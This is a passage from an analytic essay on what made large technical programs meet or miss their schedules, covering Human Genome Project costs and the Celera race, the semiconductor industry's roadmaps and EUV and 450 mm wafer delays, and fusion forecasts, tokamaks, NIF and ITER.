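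Even so, the date looked doubtful for a long time. When the third plan came out in October 1998, the project was eight years old and had finished about 6% of the human sequence. Anyone who judged it by that share would have predicted failure, yet the centres did most of the remaining 94% in four and a half years. Such a low share could mean that a program was making the work cheaper before doing most of it, or that it was about to miss its date. Only the price of sequencing and the centres' capacity showed which was the case.

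### What made sequencing cheaper

The price of sequencing fell in two stages, and the timing helps to separate the possible causes. It was $2 to $5 a base in 1990 and about 50 cents by October 1998. By November 2002 it was below 9 cents, at least another fivefold drop in four years.

New machines account for much of the second stage but cannot account for the first. These machines sorted DNA fragments in thin tubes, or capillaries, instead of a slab of gel, and needed less human labour. They reached the centres in 1999 and worked poorly for the first few months. By January 2000, Collins and colleagues report, the twenty centres together were reading 1,000 bases a second, whereas the best-equipped laboratory of the mid-1980s could manage about 1,000 a day. (The later figure must count raw readings, since finished sequence came out much more slowly.)

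The capillary machines are some evidence against the view that the method already worked, because in 1990 NIH and DOE had listed capillaries among the "entirely new approaches" they might need if the existing technology did not improve enough. But a capillary machine changes only how the fragments are sorted. Sanger's chemistry still produced them, and the project did not depend on any of the more radical ideas on the 1990 list, such as reading DNA with a scanning microscope.

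The project's leaders prefer to explain both stages by deliberate spending on technology. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reported that in April 1996 NIH began a trial of large-scale human sequencing at six American centres, budgeted at $60 million over three years. The centres were to sequence about 3% of human DNA in the first two years, and NIH would expand the work if the trial succeeded. Collins and colleagues credit these trials with a series of improvements in preparing DNA and tracking samples, the steps that had taken most of the time in 1988. Better enzymes and dyes also helped. NIH withdrew support from centres that could not reach the highest levels of output and cost efficiency, which gave the others a strong reason to improve. Public money had also helped to develop capillary sequencing, so the capillary machines were partly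 a result of this policy.

The spending required is less clear. In 1993 Collins and Galas estimated that sequencing technology alone needed $100 million a year, starting immediately, for the project to finish by 2005, and complained that such work had been short of funds. The whole project received about $170 million in the following fiscal year, and that money also had to cover maps, databases and training. The centres still reached the later price goals, so either the estimate was too high or others helped, including instrument companies and the Wellcome Trust.

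The smaller genomes gave the centres practice in sequencing whole genomes. *E. coli* has about 4.5 million bases, about 26 times as many as the largest virus sequenced by 1990, and the human genome is several hundred times longer than that of *E. coli*. Yeast and *C. elegans*, a worm whose sequence was 80% complete in October 1998, have genomes intermediate in size. Each of these genomes was useful to biologists, so the project had results to show well before it had sequenced much human DNA. The practice probably also made the schedule safer by exposing problems with assembly and finishing while they were still small. But nobody sequenced a human genome without such practice, so its effect on the completion date is hard to measure.

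Early data release looks like a weaker cause. From 1991 the agencies asked laboratories to release data within six months. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the sequencing centres agreed to put each assembled stretch of more than one or two thousand bases into a public database within 24 hours. The rule was meant to make the data useful sooner, and it did. It may also have helped the schedule, because NIH staff used weekly counts of the finished bases each centre deposited to see which centres were falling behind. But these counts did not themselves make sequencing cheaper, and its price was already falling before 1996.

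### The race with Celera

In May 1998, a new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would also sequence the human genome. Its president was Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist. Celera planned to skip the clone-by-clone stage, break the whole genome into small fragments at once and reassemble them by computer. The public project's leaders doubted that the assembly would work well, but they also worried that if it did, scientists would have to pay a subscription to see the human genome.

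In February 1999, at a meeting in Houston, Collins proposed bringing the working draft forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. Less than 15% of the genome was done at the time. The centres had found that attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year nearly always failed, and his plan required roughly a tenfold increase within months. Their directors agreed, and the draft was ready in June 2000. Celera published its sequence in February 2001, a day after the public consortium published its draft.

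The IBM Center for The Business of Government describes this as a crisis in which Collins changed both the scientific strategy and the organisation. Collins and colleagues acknowledge Celera's influence but give more weight to factors within the project. They write that leaders of the large centres had been calling for a faster program since the mid-1990s, and that the necessary technical advances existed by the time of the Houston meeting. They managed the project, so they have an interest in this version. Still, a rival can make people hurry only if they have some way of going faster, and competition in 1990 would not have supplied machines that read 1,000 bases a second.

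Celera's challenge affected the deadline less than it affected the draft. It may partly explain why the project finished in 2003 instead of 2005, since the agencies adopted the earlier date five months after the company's announcement. From October 1998, the centres needed to finish an average of about 390 million bases a year to meet the original deadline, a little over four times their output at the time. By late 2002, they had reached more than fifteen times their 1998 output. Some of that growth was a response to Celera, but it far exceeded what the original deadline required.

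### Was it the method or the money?

The funding explanation also fits the genome project, which received $2.7 billion, about 90% of what its sponsors had forecast in constant dollars. American fusion research received 29% of the money in ERDA's reference plan. Comparing the two totals therefore cannot show whether money or method made the difference, because the genome project had both the money and a working method.

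The early years are a somewhat better comparison, because the genome project was short of money then. Its budgets, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| Fiscal year | Needed under the 1990 plan | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 135.1 | 134.8 |
| 1992 | 169.2 | 166.2 |
| 1993 | 218.9 | 170.6 |
| 1994 | 246.8 | about 170 |

The figures for 1991 to 1993 are from Collins and Galas, and the 1994 appropriation is from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The project received 78% of what it needed in 1993 and 69% in 1994. The 1993 share was almost the same as fusion's in fiscal 1978, when fusion received 79% of its reference budget. Sequencing fell behind in these years, and Collins told BioWorld that the roadblock was now money. The project kept its final date, but its funding shortage was temporary, unlike fusion's. By fiscal 1998 NIH alone was spending about $170 million a year on the project.

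A working method may have helped to bring that money in. By the middle of 1996 Congress could see a detailed genetic map, a complete yeast genome and a falling price, which made the next appropriation easier to defend. Fusion's sponsors could see temperatures and confinement times, but a power plant stayed decades away. Rowberg argues that Congress lost patience with fusion partly because a practical plant was further off than it had believed. If early results do make a program easier to fund, the method and the money are not fully separate explanations. But this is a guess about what moved Congress, and $200 million a year was a much smaller request than the billion-dollar peaks of the fusion plan.

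## The case that a shared schedule brings about progress: the semiconductor roadmaps

The managers of the Human Genome Project could track each centre's output and reassign the work of a slow one, but nobody had that power in the chip industry. Progress there depended on rival chipmakers in several countries and on the separate firms that sold them machines and materials. Yet these companies reached one new generation of chips after another at roughly the same time. People who credit a shared schedule argue that the published roadmaps made this possible, because a firm that knew when the others would be ready could justify the expense of being ready at the same time.

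Gordon Moore also came to see his law as "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, describes the law as a prediction that became a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Why no firm gains by being ready alone

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography. A machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. A light-sensitive coating on the wafer, called the resist, records the pattern. Printing finer patterns requires a better machine, better masks, a resist that responds to the new machine's light, and instruments that can measure the result. Different firms make these products, and each product is useless without the others.

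Chipmaking tools and materials take years to develop. According to the 2007 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, suppliers had to deliver trial versions two to three years before chipmakers started production. A machine maker therefore had to spend money before it knew whether the resist its machine needed would exist or whether anyone would buy the machine.

Suppose the machine maker can be ready in two years by spending heavily, or in three at its normal pace. If it takes two years and the resist maker takes three, the machine sits unsold for a year and the extra spending is wasted. The resist maker faces the same choice. If each expects the other to take three years, both should take three, and if each expects two, both should hurry. Either pace can therefore persist, and neither firm can change it alone. A published date can change the pace for both, provided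 each firm believes the other will act on it.

The historian David Brock takes roughly the view that a shared schedule brought about the progress described by Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* reports that he compares the law to an act of Congress, in that the industry's leading institutions agreed to keep it going because it helped them coordinate. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired, takes the opposite view, that the law is inherent in the materials of microelectronics and people can do little to speed it up. If Kelly is right, the roadmaps only described progress that would have come anyway.

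### How the industry made its roadmaps

The American roadmaps grew out of fear of Japanese competition. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American chipmakers were rapidly losing ground. The government responded by paying half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers with a budget of $200 million a year (Flamm, 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*).

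The first attempt at an industry-wide schedule came from MicroTech 2000, a workshop held by a federal advisory committee and the White House science office in April 1991. Its participants drew up a deliberately ambitious plan to make chips with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, about one generation sooner than people expected. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at SEMATECH, recall a general sense in the industry that it could go faster, but also doubts about whether it would be worth the expense.

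The committee asked the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, to take over the work. Moore chaired the SIA's technology committee. In November 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. Eleven working groups had each drafted a 15-year plan for one part of the process, such as lithography or the wiring between transistors, and they used the meeting to check their plans against one another. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, allowing 35% for lithography and 25% for etching and the metal layers, so a supplier could see what its product might cost as well as when chipmakers would need it.

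Eight groups with almost 300 people produced the 1994 edition through a similar process, and a third national edition followed in 1997. In 1998 trade associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined, and the first international edition came out the next year. By 2013 there were 17 working groups. Competitors who meet to discuss when they will introduce new products would normally draw antitrust scrutiny, but Flamm notes that an American law of the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited immunity.

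The working groups coloured each cell in their tables to show how much confidence they had in it. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow that they knew of one but still had to develop it, and red that nobody knew of one. Another mark showed that a temporary workaround would let production start on time. The groups hoped that cells would turn from red to yellow to white in later editions as research progressed.

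Funders used the roadmaps. The 1992 working groups concluded that the industry's investments were unbalanced between manufacturing and areas such as chip design, testing and packaging. SEMATECH's board started programs in those areas the following year. According to Spencer and Seidel, the 1994 roadmap became SEMATECH's strategic plan, and the US government used it to help set its priorities for chip research.

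### Why the dates came from the top

Specialists who must publicly name a date have reason to choose one they are sure they can meet. In *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*, a 2005 conference paper from Intel, Allan explains that the roadmap's headline table provided a "top-down business incentive" to balance the working groups' tendency to become conservative. The coordinating committee set the feature size for each year, based partly on the economic case for keeping up the historical rate of progress. The groups then worked out what their own technology would need to do to reach that size.

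A working group could link a row in its table, such as the required precision of a transistor's dimensions, to a row in the headline table. If the committee later brought the headline row forward by a year, the linked row moved with it unless the group changed it. Anyone who wanted to go more slowly therefore had to make the case for it.

The committee also assumed continued progress when the evidence was unclear. In 1994 many experts doubted that Moore's law could hold for another 15 years, but the participants could not agree on how to forecast a slowdown, so the committee did not plan for one. In July 2000 it chose the most aggressive of three scenarios for that year's update, which it published as *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*. Some working groups' tables did not yet match the new dates.

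Dates chosen this way are useful for working out what would have to change for the industry to keep its pace, but they are a poor guide to what specialists think is most likely.

### Predicted and actual dates

The table compares the 1991 workshop's plan and three editions of the roadmap with what happened. Where a plan used a slightly different feature size, the table gives it in brackets.

| Generation | MicroTech 2000 (1991) | 1992 edition | 1994 edition | 1999 edition | Outcome |
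|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 | Already reached | 1997 or 1998 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 2001 | 1999 | 1999 or 2000 |
| 130 nm | 2000 (120 nm) | 2004 (120 nm) | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 or 2002 |
| 90 nm | No date | 2007 (100 nm) | 2007 (100 nm) | 2005 (100 nm) | 2004 |

Most rows in the outcome column have two dates because the sources disagree. Flamm writes that 250-nanometre chips arrived a year ahead of the 1994 roadmap, which means 1997, and the roadmap committee's tables from around 2000 put the next two generations in 1999 and 2001. But the 2007 edition of the roadmap, using later industry surveys, describes a steady two-year cycle from 250 nanometres in 1998 to 90 in 2004, which would put those two generations in 2000 and 2002.

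The roadmaps of 1992 and 1994 were too slow on either set of dates. The industry reached 180 nanometres one or two years early and 130 nanometres two or three years early. In 2004 it was making features smaller than those the 1994 edition had scheduled for 2007. The MicroTech 2000 plan was too fast by a year or two, although some of that gap may be because it aimed for samples and early production rather than large volumes.

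These were milestones for the leading companies, but the others followed soon after. According to the 2007 edition, each new generation had historically reached 20 to 30% of the industry's manufacturing capacity within a year of first production.

Memory chips give a more direct measure of density, the number of bits in a given area. The 1992 table scheduled a one-gigabit chip of 500 square millimetres for 2001, or 0.2 gigabits per square centimetre. According to the 1999 edition, chips in production that year had already reached that density. A 256-megabit chip measured 132 square millimetres, compared with 320 in the 1992 table, although the two figures may describe different points in a chip's life, since manufacturers usually shrink a design after introducing it. The roadmaps also projected processor speed, and those projections turned out to be much less accurate.

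The committees were slow to believe in the faster pace. The 1997 edition adopted two-year intervals, according to Flamm, but the 1999 edition went back to three. In 2000 the committee accepted that 130-nanometre chips would arrive in 2001, but all three of its scenarios had the industry then returning to a three-year cycle. Memory chips eventually did return to one. The 2007 edition lists 65 nanometres for 2007, three years after 90, though flash memory was still on a two-year cycle.

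### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The roadmaps did worse at predicting how the industry would make its chips. Their best-known miss is extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends mainly on its light. The usual formula is

half-pitch = *k* × wavelength ÷ *NA*

where the half-pitch is half the spacing between neighbouring lines, *NA* (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* reflects the difficulty of the process. For a single exposure, *k* cannot be lower than 0.25. The standard machines of the 2000s used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In air, *NA* cannot exceed 1, so these machines could not print a half-pitch below about 48 nanometres (0.25 × 193).

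EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth that of the light it was meant to replace. The 2013 edition of the ITRS called EUV "the official hope of the industry to advance Moore's law" and reported that it was delayed. The light sources were too weak, the resists were too slow, and the masks were not yet flat enough or free of defects. Chipmakers began to use EUV in volume production only at the end of the 2010s.

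Two substitutes kept density rising in the meantime. The first was immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer. Light bends less sharply as it passes from glass into water than into air, so *NA* can rise to about 1.35, and the limit falls to about 36 nanometres. The second was multiple patterning, in which the chipmaker prints every other line, then prints the ones in between. Two patterns with a half-pitch of 44 nanometres combine to make one of 22.

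The 2013 edition estimated that double patterning would almost double the cost of lithography. Double patterning also restricted the layouts designers could draw. EUV would not need a second exposure until the half-pitch approached 11 nanometres.

Something similar had happened before. At SEMATECH's first lithography workshop, in 1987 or 1988, planners listed X-rays as an option for the 0.35-micrometre generation, but in 1994 the industry decided to extend the ultraviolet technology it already had. In both cases, the planners had the wrong machine in mind, but features kept shrinking because chipmakers had another way to print them. ERDA's fusion planners had alternatives to the tokamak on paper, but none that already worked.

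EUV also shows a limit of shared schedules. Every firm involved knew the industry was waiting for a brighter light source, but it was not ready on time. Engineers can learn from a schedule when others need their work, but they still have to find a solution.

### The larger wafer that nobody adopted

The other large miss, the move to 450-millimetre wafers, had less to do with physics. Chipmakers process whole wafers at a time, so a larger wafer yields more chips for the same number of steps. The industry moved from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300, and the 2005 roadmap scheduled 450 for 2012. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. SEMATECH's manufacturing arm considered the change necessary to cut costs by 30% and halve production time by 2012.

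Two years later the committee replaced the date with a range, 2012 to 2016. The 2007 edition explains that suppliers needed early versions of their equipment by 2009 to have it in production by 2012, but no major supplier had announced plans even for a prototype by 2012. Wafer makers expected to move from research to development in 2009. With 300-millimetre wafers, that step had come about seven years before production, which suggested that production would begin in 2016.

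Money was the deeper problem. Factories using 300-millimetre wafers had delivered their promised savings only at a scale of $4 billion or more, and a 450-millimetre factory would probably have to be even larger, too large for many companies. With so few likely customers, equipment makers had reason to delay investing. The committee noted that 2012 might be the right date for the industry as a whole, but that the "decision of individual companies may differ".

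The same organisation had published a date for the larger wafer, through the same process and to the same firms, but the wafer had not arrived by 2013 and chipmakers never adopted it. A shared schedule could help when each firm would profit from being ready as long as the others were too. With the larger wafer, equipment makers risked losing money even if everyone else was on time, because they might sell too few machines to recover their costs.

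### Why the roadmap ended

In July 2016 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) published the final edition of the roadmap, which it announced in *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016). Semiconductor Digest's *New roadmap, new strategy* reports that the SIA had already told participants it would not fund any more editions. The association cited falling participation by companies and its wish to pursue other projects.

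Feature size had also become less useful for planning. For decades smaller features had made chips both cheaper and better, so the whole industry could plan around one number. By 2013 the committee reported that customers such as phone makers decided what a chip should do, and that low power consumption mattered more than speed. Features were also shrinking at different rates in different products, and the committee had stopped using the term "technology node" in its tables because it caused so much confusion.

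Shrinking transistors was getting too expensive. The 2007 edition listed memory features as small as 9 nanometres for 2022, but acknowledged that most people in the industry could not imagine how it would afford another 15 years of rising factory costs. According to HPCwire, the final edition expected the traditional way of shrinking transistors to become uneconomical in 2021, although it maintained that Moore's law would continue by other means, such as stacking circuits in layers.

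For the last edition of the ITRS, the organisers replaced its 17 working groups with seven teams and started from the needs of whole computer systems instead of the transistor. Paolo Gargini, who had long led the ITRS, took this approach to the engineering society IEEE, which announced the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems in May 2016. Semiconductor Digest reports that the new roadmap covers software and computer architecture as well as chips. It has continued since, and IEEE lists a 2025 update as the latest. One of its teams still sets out requirements for logic and memory chips 15 years ahead, and another predicts how far existing lithography can go and where it needs to improve.

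### Did the roadmap set the pace?

The simplest objection is that chips were improving just as fast before the 1992 roadmap. Spencer and Seidel put the first 1,000-bit memory chips around 1970, and their table gives 16 megabits for 1992. That is 14 doublings in 22 years, or a fourfold increase about every three years. The roadmap's planners scheduled a fourfold increase every three years until 2007. They were extending an existing trend, so they can hardly have caused it.

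One defence is that Moore's law already gave the industry a shared schedule before 1992. *What is the IRDS?*, IEEE's history of the roadmaps, treats Moore's 1965 article as the first of them. This may be true, but it makes the claim that a shared schedule brings about progress much harder to test, because there was almost no chip industry before 1965 to compare with. It also suggests that firms could coordinate without committees and coloured tables.

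The second reply is that keeping to the trend became harder. Each generation required more research and more expensive factories, and the firms started to collaborate because they could no longer afford the investment alone. The roadmap may therefore have helped even if progress only continued at the same speed, but nobody knows how much it would have slowed without the roadmap.

The change from a three-year to a two-year cycle is better evidence, because the pace changed after the planning began. Flamm, who helped shape US policy on SEMATECH, makes the strongest case. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a strategy of cutting the interval between generations from three years to two, with the roadmap as a central part. Chipmakers and suppliers worked out together which technologies they would need and when, and put more research into any that threatened to hold up the rest. The interval then fell to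 two years.

The 1994 roadmap still scheduled a new generation every three years, which put 180-nanometre chips in 2001, but they appeared at least a year earlier. This complicates the claim that the roadmap's dates were self-fulfilling. Firms evidently treated the published dates as something to beat, since a chipmaker that only met them could expect a rival to have got there first. This fits the ITRS committee's remark that companies used the roadmap to measure themselves against one another.

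But competition drove much of the progress. Flamm acknowledges that competitive pressure was growing around the world and that introducing new technology faster was a logical response. He compares the two-year cycle to a bullet train that no firm could safely get off while its rivals might stay on. Despite repeated calls to slow down and improve profits, no firm slowed down.

Price data support the same conclusion. Flamm calculates that memory chips, adjusted for quality, became about 8% cheaper each year between 1991 and 1995, and 48% cheaper each year between 1995 and 1999. For microprocessors, the rate rose from 40% to 62%. These products depend most on small features, so the roadmap's supporters would expect them to lead the decline. However, the rate also rose for thyristors and rectifiers, from less than 1% a year to 13%. These are simple parts for controlling electric power, and they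 do not need the latest manufacturing technology. A roadmap for shrinking transistors is therefore unlikely to explain all of the fall in prices across the industry.

Competition explains why a chipmaker would want to move faster, but it explains less well why the suppliers were ready. A chipmaker could not have started production a year early unless the firms making machines, masks and resists had also begun their work earlier. Joint planning is a plausible reason they did.

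Intel was also a large enough customer to lead its suppliers. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history of Moore's law, argues that Moore and his associates established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of the whole industry, because Intel could not keep up with Moore's law unless its suppliers did. The roadmaps also helped Intel to dominate its competitors until the mid-2010s. In 2013 the ITRS committee recalled that makers of logic chips, Intel's business, had moved to the two-year cycle first and memory makers had followed. Intel spent years promoting a public roadmap, which suggests that its managers did not think they could set the pace through orders alone, though perhaps they could have.

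The other two explanations also fit the chip industry. When the 1992 roadmap came out, manufacturers were already selling chips with 0.5-micrometre features, so they had a working method and were trying to improve it. Their income was also growing. Sales had risen by an average of about 17% a year, so each generation of chips could help pay for the next without a vote in Congress. The roadmap may have helped firms use advantages they already had.

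Chips have kept getting denser since the ITRS ended, but this is weak evidence about whether the industry needed it. The plan was never binding, a successor exists, and engineers had begun work on many of the later advances while the old roadmap was still running. The need for a roadmap may also have shrunk, because factories became too expensive for most companies and the few chipmakers left at the leading edge can settle dates directly with their main suppliers. The case for the roadmap is strongest for the 1990s, when there were many more leading-edge chipmakers to coordinate.

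## Would full funding have produced fusion power on time?

On the funding view, the 1976 fusion plan was sound and lacked only money. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) makes one of the boldest versions of this claim, that with at least $30 billion a year from 1980, fusion power would probably have taken off by the turn of the century. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a sceptical review, complains that generations of physics students learned much the same thing, that fusion faced no major obstacle if the public paid. Others think the schedule depends on having a working method. They answer that nobody knew how to build a fusion reactor in 1976, so a larger budget would mostly have made the setbacks come sooner.

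Three pieces of evidence give some idea of what the missing money could have bought, although no one can test this directly. Some fusion forecasts had target dates before the budget cuts, the United States built one of the plan's large machines, and governments later spent billions on two others.

### Forecasts with no budget attached

Fusion forecasts predate the 1976 plan, and most included no budget. At the first Atoms for Peace conference, in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that fusion would generate electricity within a couple of decades. According to Modern Power Systems, when reporters at the next conference, in 1958, asked how much longer he now thought it would take, he replied that it would take twenty minus two years.

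Few later forecasters kept to their dates so strictly. According to a February 1968 report reprinted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, David Rose, a fusion engineer at MIT, thought full-scale development could begin within five years and might put power on the grid 20 to 30 years after that. In Lab News' *Predicting the future is a risky business*, a visitor to the Joint European Torus (JET), a large tokamak in England, recalls scientists there telling him in 1999 that a commercial reactor was at least 15 years off.

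| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | Fusion electricity by about 1975 | No plant |
| 1960 | A report on Europe's energy | About 250 fusion plants in Europe by 1980 | No plant |
| 1968 | David Rose | Power on the grid between 1993 and 2003 | No plant |
| 1999 | Scientists at JET | A commercial reactor in 2014 at the earliest | No plant, so not contradicted |
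| 2006 | Officials quoted by the BBC | 10 to 20% of the world's energy by 2100 | Still open |

The deadlines in the 1955 and 1960 forecasts had passed by 1980, before the deep cuts in American fusion budgets, so those cuts can't explain why the forecasts failed. The forecasters may have assumed a bigger program than the one that existed in the 1960s, but they didn't state that condition beforehand. A simpler explanation comes from Dean, who generally blames a lack of money. He writes that plasma turned out to be much harder to confine magnetically than scientists had hoped, and that this led the United States, Britain and Russia to declassify their research in 1958.

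ERDA's 1976 plan had a reference date of 1998, exactly in the middle of Rose's range. The planners had worked through the machines and costs one by one, which Rose had not, but they arrived at a date that fusion scientists had already been giving when money was much scarcer.

An old joke says that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Peter Turchi, a physicist with 60 years in the field, thinks the joke understates the problem. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to Physics Today, Turchi (2022) recalls that a reactor was expected in 10 years when the research was 10 years old, and in 20 years when it was 20 years old. By that rule, the promised date moves two years later for every year that passes. The forecasts above don't fit the rule very well, since Bhabha already expected a 20-year wait when the field was only a few years old.

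Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot the dates predicted in forecasts made between 1986 and 2025 against the years the forecasts were made. If forecasters were closing in on a real date, the trend would eventually meet the line where the predicted year equals the year of the forecast. They conclude from the plot that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. This conclusion is stronger than the plot supports, because a trend in forecasts mostly measures the habits of forecasters, who may have been wrong about the physics, the money, or both. The journalist Charles Seife argues in a history of fusion that grand hopes push researchers into unjustified claims, though a reviewer objects in *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* that he built his story around a few isolated people.

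### What the large tokamaks found

The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was the largest of the 1976 plan's machines to be built. It was due to start running in mid-1981 but made its first plasma on 24 December 1982, about a year and a half late. By then, American fusion funding had fallen below even the plan's slow path. The reactor's designers had hoped for breakeven. In experiments that began in December 1993, using a full mixture of deuterium and tritium, it reached 10.7 megawatts of fusion power for roughly 40 megawatts of heating, a gain of about 0.27.

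JET did better, reaching a peak of 16 megawatts and a gain of 0.63 in 1997, which Rafelski and Steinmetz describe as still the record for magnetic confinement. Later experiments at JET held about 10 megawatts for several seconds, at a gain of about 0.4, according to *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022). Dean writes that the Princeton machine, JET and Japan's JT-60 all achieved conditions "approximating" breakeven. This overstates Princeton's result, and JT-60 never burned tritium, so its gain was calculated from experiments with deuterium alone.

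Part of the shortfall came from something the planners had worried about but could not have measured in 1976. The early tokamaks heated their plasma mainly by driving an electric current through it. A hotter plasma resists the current less, so this heating fades well before reactor temperatures, and a reactor needs particle beams or radio waves as well. When experimenters turned up the beams, around 1980, they found that the plasma lost its heat faster the harder they heated it. As a rough rule, the confinement time *τ* fell with the square root of the heating power *P*:

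*τ* ∝ 1 ÷ √*P*

The confinement time, *τ*, was inversely proportional to the square root of the heating power, *P*. The energy held in the plasma is *P* × *τ*, so four times the heating gave only twice the energy. Physicists usually measure how close a plasma is to ignition by multiplying its density, temperature and confinement time. In a machine of fixed size, density times temperature is proportional to the energy held, so this product varies as *P* × *τ* × *τ*. The *P*s cancel, so more heating made the plasma hotter but brought it no closer to ignition.

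A larger machine or a stronger current would help, but both cost money. In 1982, Fritz Wagner and his colleagues at ASDEX, a tokamak in Garching, Germany, found another remedy by accident. Above a certain heating power, the plasma switched abruptly to a state where it lost heat much more slowly at its edge, and the confinement time, *τ*, roughly doubled. The product depends on the square of *τ*, so doubling *τ* quadruples it. Physicists named the new state the high-confinement mode, or H-mode, and called the ordinary state L-mode. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, notes that the hotter edge also raises the pressure of the plasma.

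Within a few years, the program had one bad surprise and one good one in the physics. ASDEX had a divertor, which uses magnetic fields to steer stray particles away from the wall, and this made H-mode much easier to reach. The Princeton reactor had a round plasma and no divertor because its designers had settled on both before anyone knew about H-mode. JET's design was more adaptable, so it could use the discovery.

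A better-funded program might well have found both effects earlier, since seeing either one required powerful beams. But it would also have committed to its next machine earlier.

### The engineering nobody has tried at scale

The least tested engineering problems in the 1976 plan involve the fast neutron released when deuterium and tritium fuse. This neutron carries about 80% of the reaction's energy out of the plasma. A power plant has to capture that energy as heat and use the same neutron to make more tritium.

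Tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years, so almost none exists in nature. Reactor designers intend to surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Burning one atom of tritium yields one neutron, and Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that each neutron must produce at least 1.05 new tritium atoms to make up for decay and losses. Some neutrons will be lost in the structure, so the blanket also needs materials that release two neutrons when one strikes them.

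A fusion power plant would need far more tritium than laboratories handle. One delivering a gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms a year, or 440 grams a day. Rafelski and Steinmetz list stocks of 60 grams at a Japanese laboratory, 40 grams at a German one and 90 grams at JET, which together would fuel the plant for about ten hours.

They call this the central unsolved problem of deuterium-tritium fusion, and think it may be harder than scaling up today's experiments to commercial size. They promote other fuels that release few or no neutrons, so they have a reason to emphasize the problem. Still, nobody has yet operated a blanket that replaces the tritium a plasma burns.

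No one has exposed a reactor's wall to years of fast neutrons, which knock atoms out of place in steel and make it radioactive. Existing tokamaks have burned tritium for only seconds at a time. The government never built the materials test reactor in ERDA's plan. According to Dean, a panel of presidential advisers complained in 1997 that a fusion budget of about $230 million was too small for significant American work in an international program on materials that stay less radioactive.

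This is the best evidence for the funding view, because some of the plan's engineering remains untested partly for lack of money. But the more of it remains untested, the less anyone can claim to know that the plan would have worked on time.

### The National Ignition Facility

The laser program got much more of what it asked for. Dean notes that inertial fusion, in which lasers crush a fuel pellet so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart, fared considerably better than magnetic fusion after 1980 because the Department of Energy's weapons programs paid for it. The program's main product was the multi-billion-dollar National Ignition Facility in Livermore, California. In 2004, while it was still being built, Dean expected it to ignite a pellet around 2010.

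The laser was complete in 2009. Its beams enter a small metal container and heat the inside walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of the pellet, and the recoil compresses the fuel. In computer models this had appeared to be enough for ignition, but the real pellets compressed unevenly and the fuel mixed with the material around it. The first ignition campaign ended in 2012 without ignition. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5.

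That was twelve years after the date Dean had given and thirteen after the laser was ready. The program had its machine, its staff and continued funding, yet the physics still took more than a decade longer than expected. Supporters of the funding view can point out that the facility did eventually succeed, and that a program that lost its money in 2012 would not have. Both points seem right, but steady funding did not keep the work on schedule.

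This episode is a reason for caution about Dean's claim that the cancelled Compact Ignition Tokamak would likely have reached ignition by 2004, because people were similarly confident about the laser. The comparison is limited because lasers and tokamaks fail for different reasons, and by the 1980s tokamak designers could draw on results from many machines of different sizes, while only Livermore had a laser this large.

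The facility also tested only the schedule for ignition, not the one for a power plant. In 1998 the leaders of laser fusion proposed a path to electricity that would start at $35 to 40 million a year and lead to a decision on a demonstration plant around 2023. Dean reports that it was never funded. A power plant would have to fire at least once a second, and Rafelski and Steinmetz write that lasers able to do this at megajoule energies remain elusive.

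### ITER

ITER, the international tokamak in France, should reach the conditions that the 1976 plan expected its machines to reach in the 1980s. Its goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. It will not generate electricity. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development* estimates that 500 megawatts of heat would make about 170 megawatts of electricity, while the heating systems alone would draw about 150.

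Lack of money has not usually been the problem. A 2021 estimate put ITER's cost at $22 billion, shared among 35 countries, yet its dates have still slipped. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected first plasma in 2016. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018 as the original date and reports that in 2016 the ITER council moved it to 2025. Under the 2024 schedule, research operation begins in 2034.

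ITER's latest delay is smaller than the move from 2025 to 2034 suggests, because the two dates are for different milestones. The 2025 date was for a brief first plasma in an incomplete machine, and the 2034 date is for real experiments in a more complete one. The burning of deuterium and tritium, the step that matters for energy, is now due in 2039, four years later than in the 2016 plan, according to *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* on the Ukrainian site 24 Kanal.

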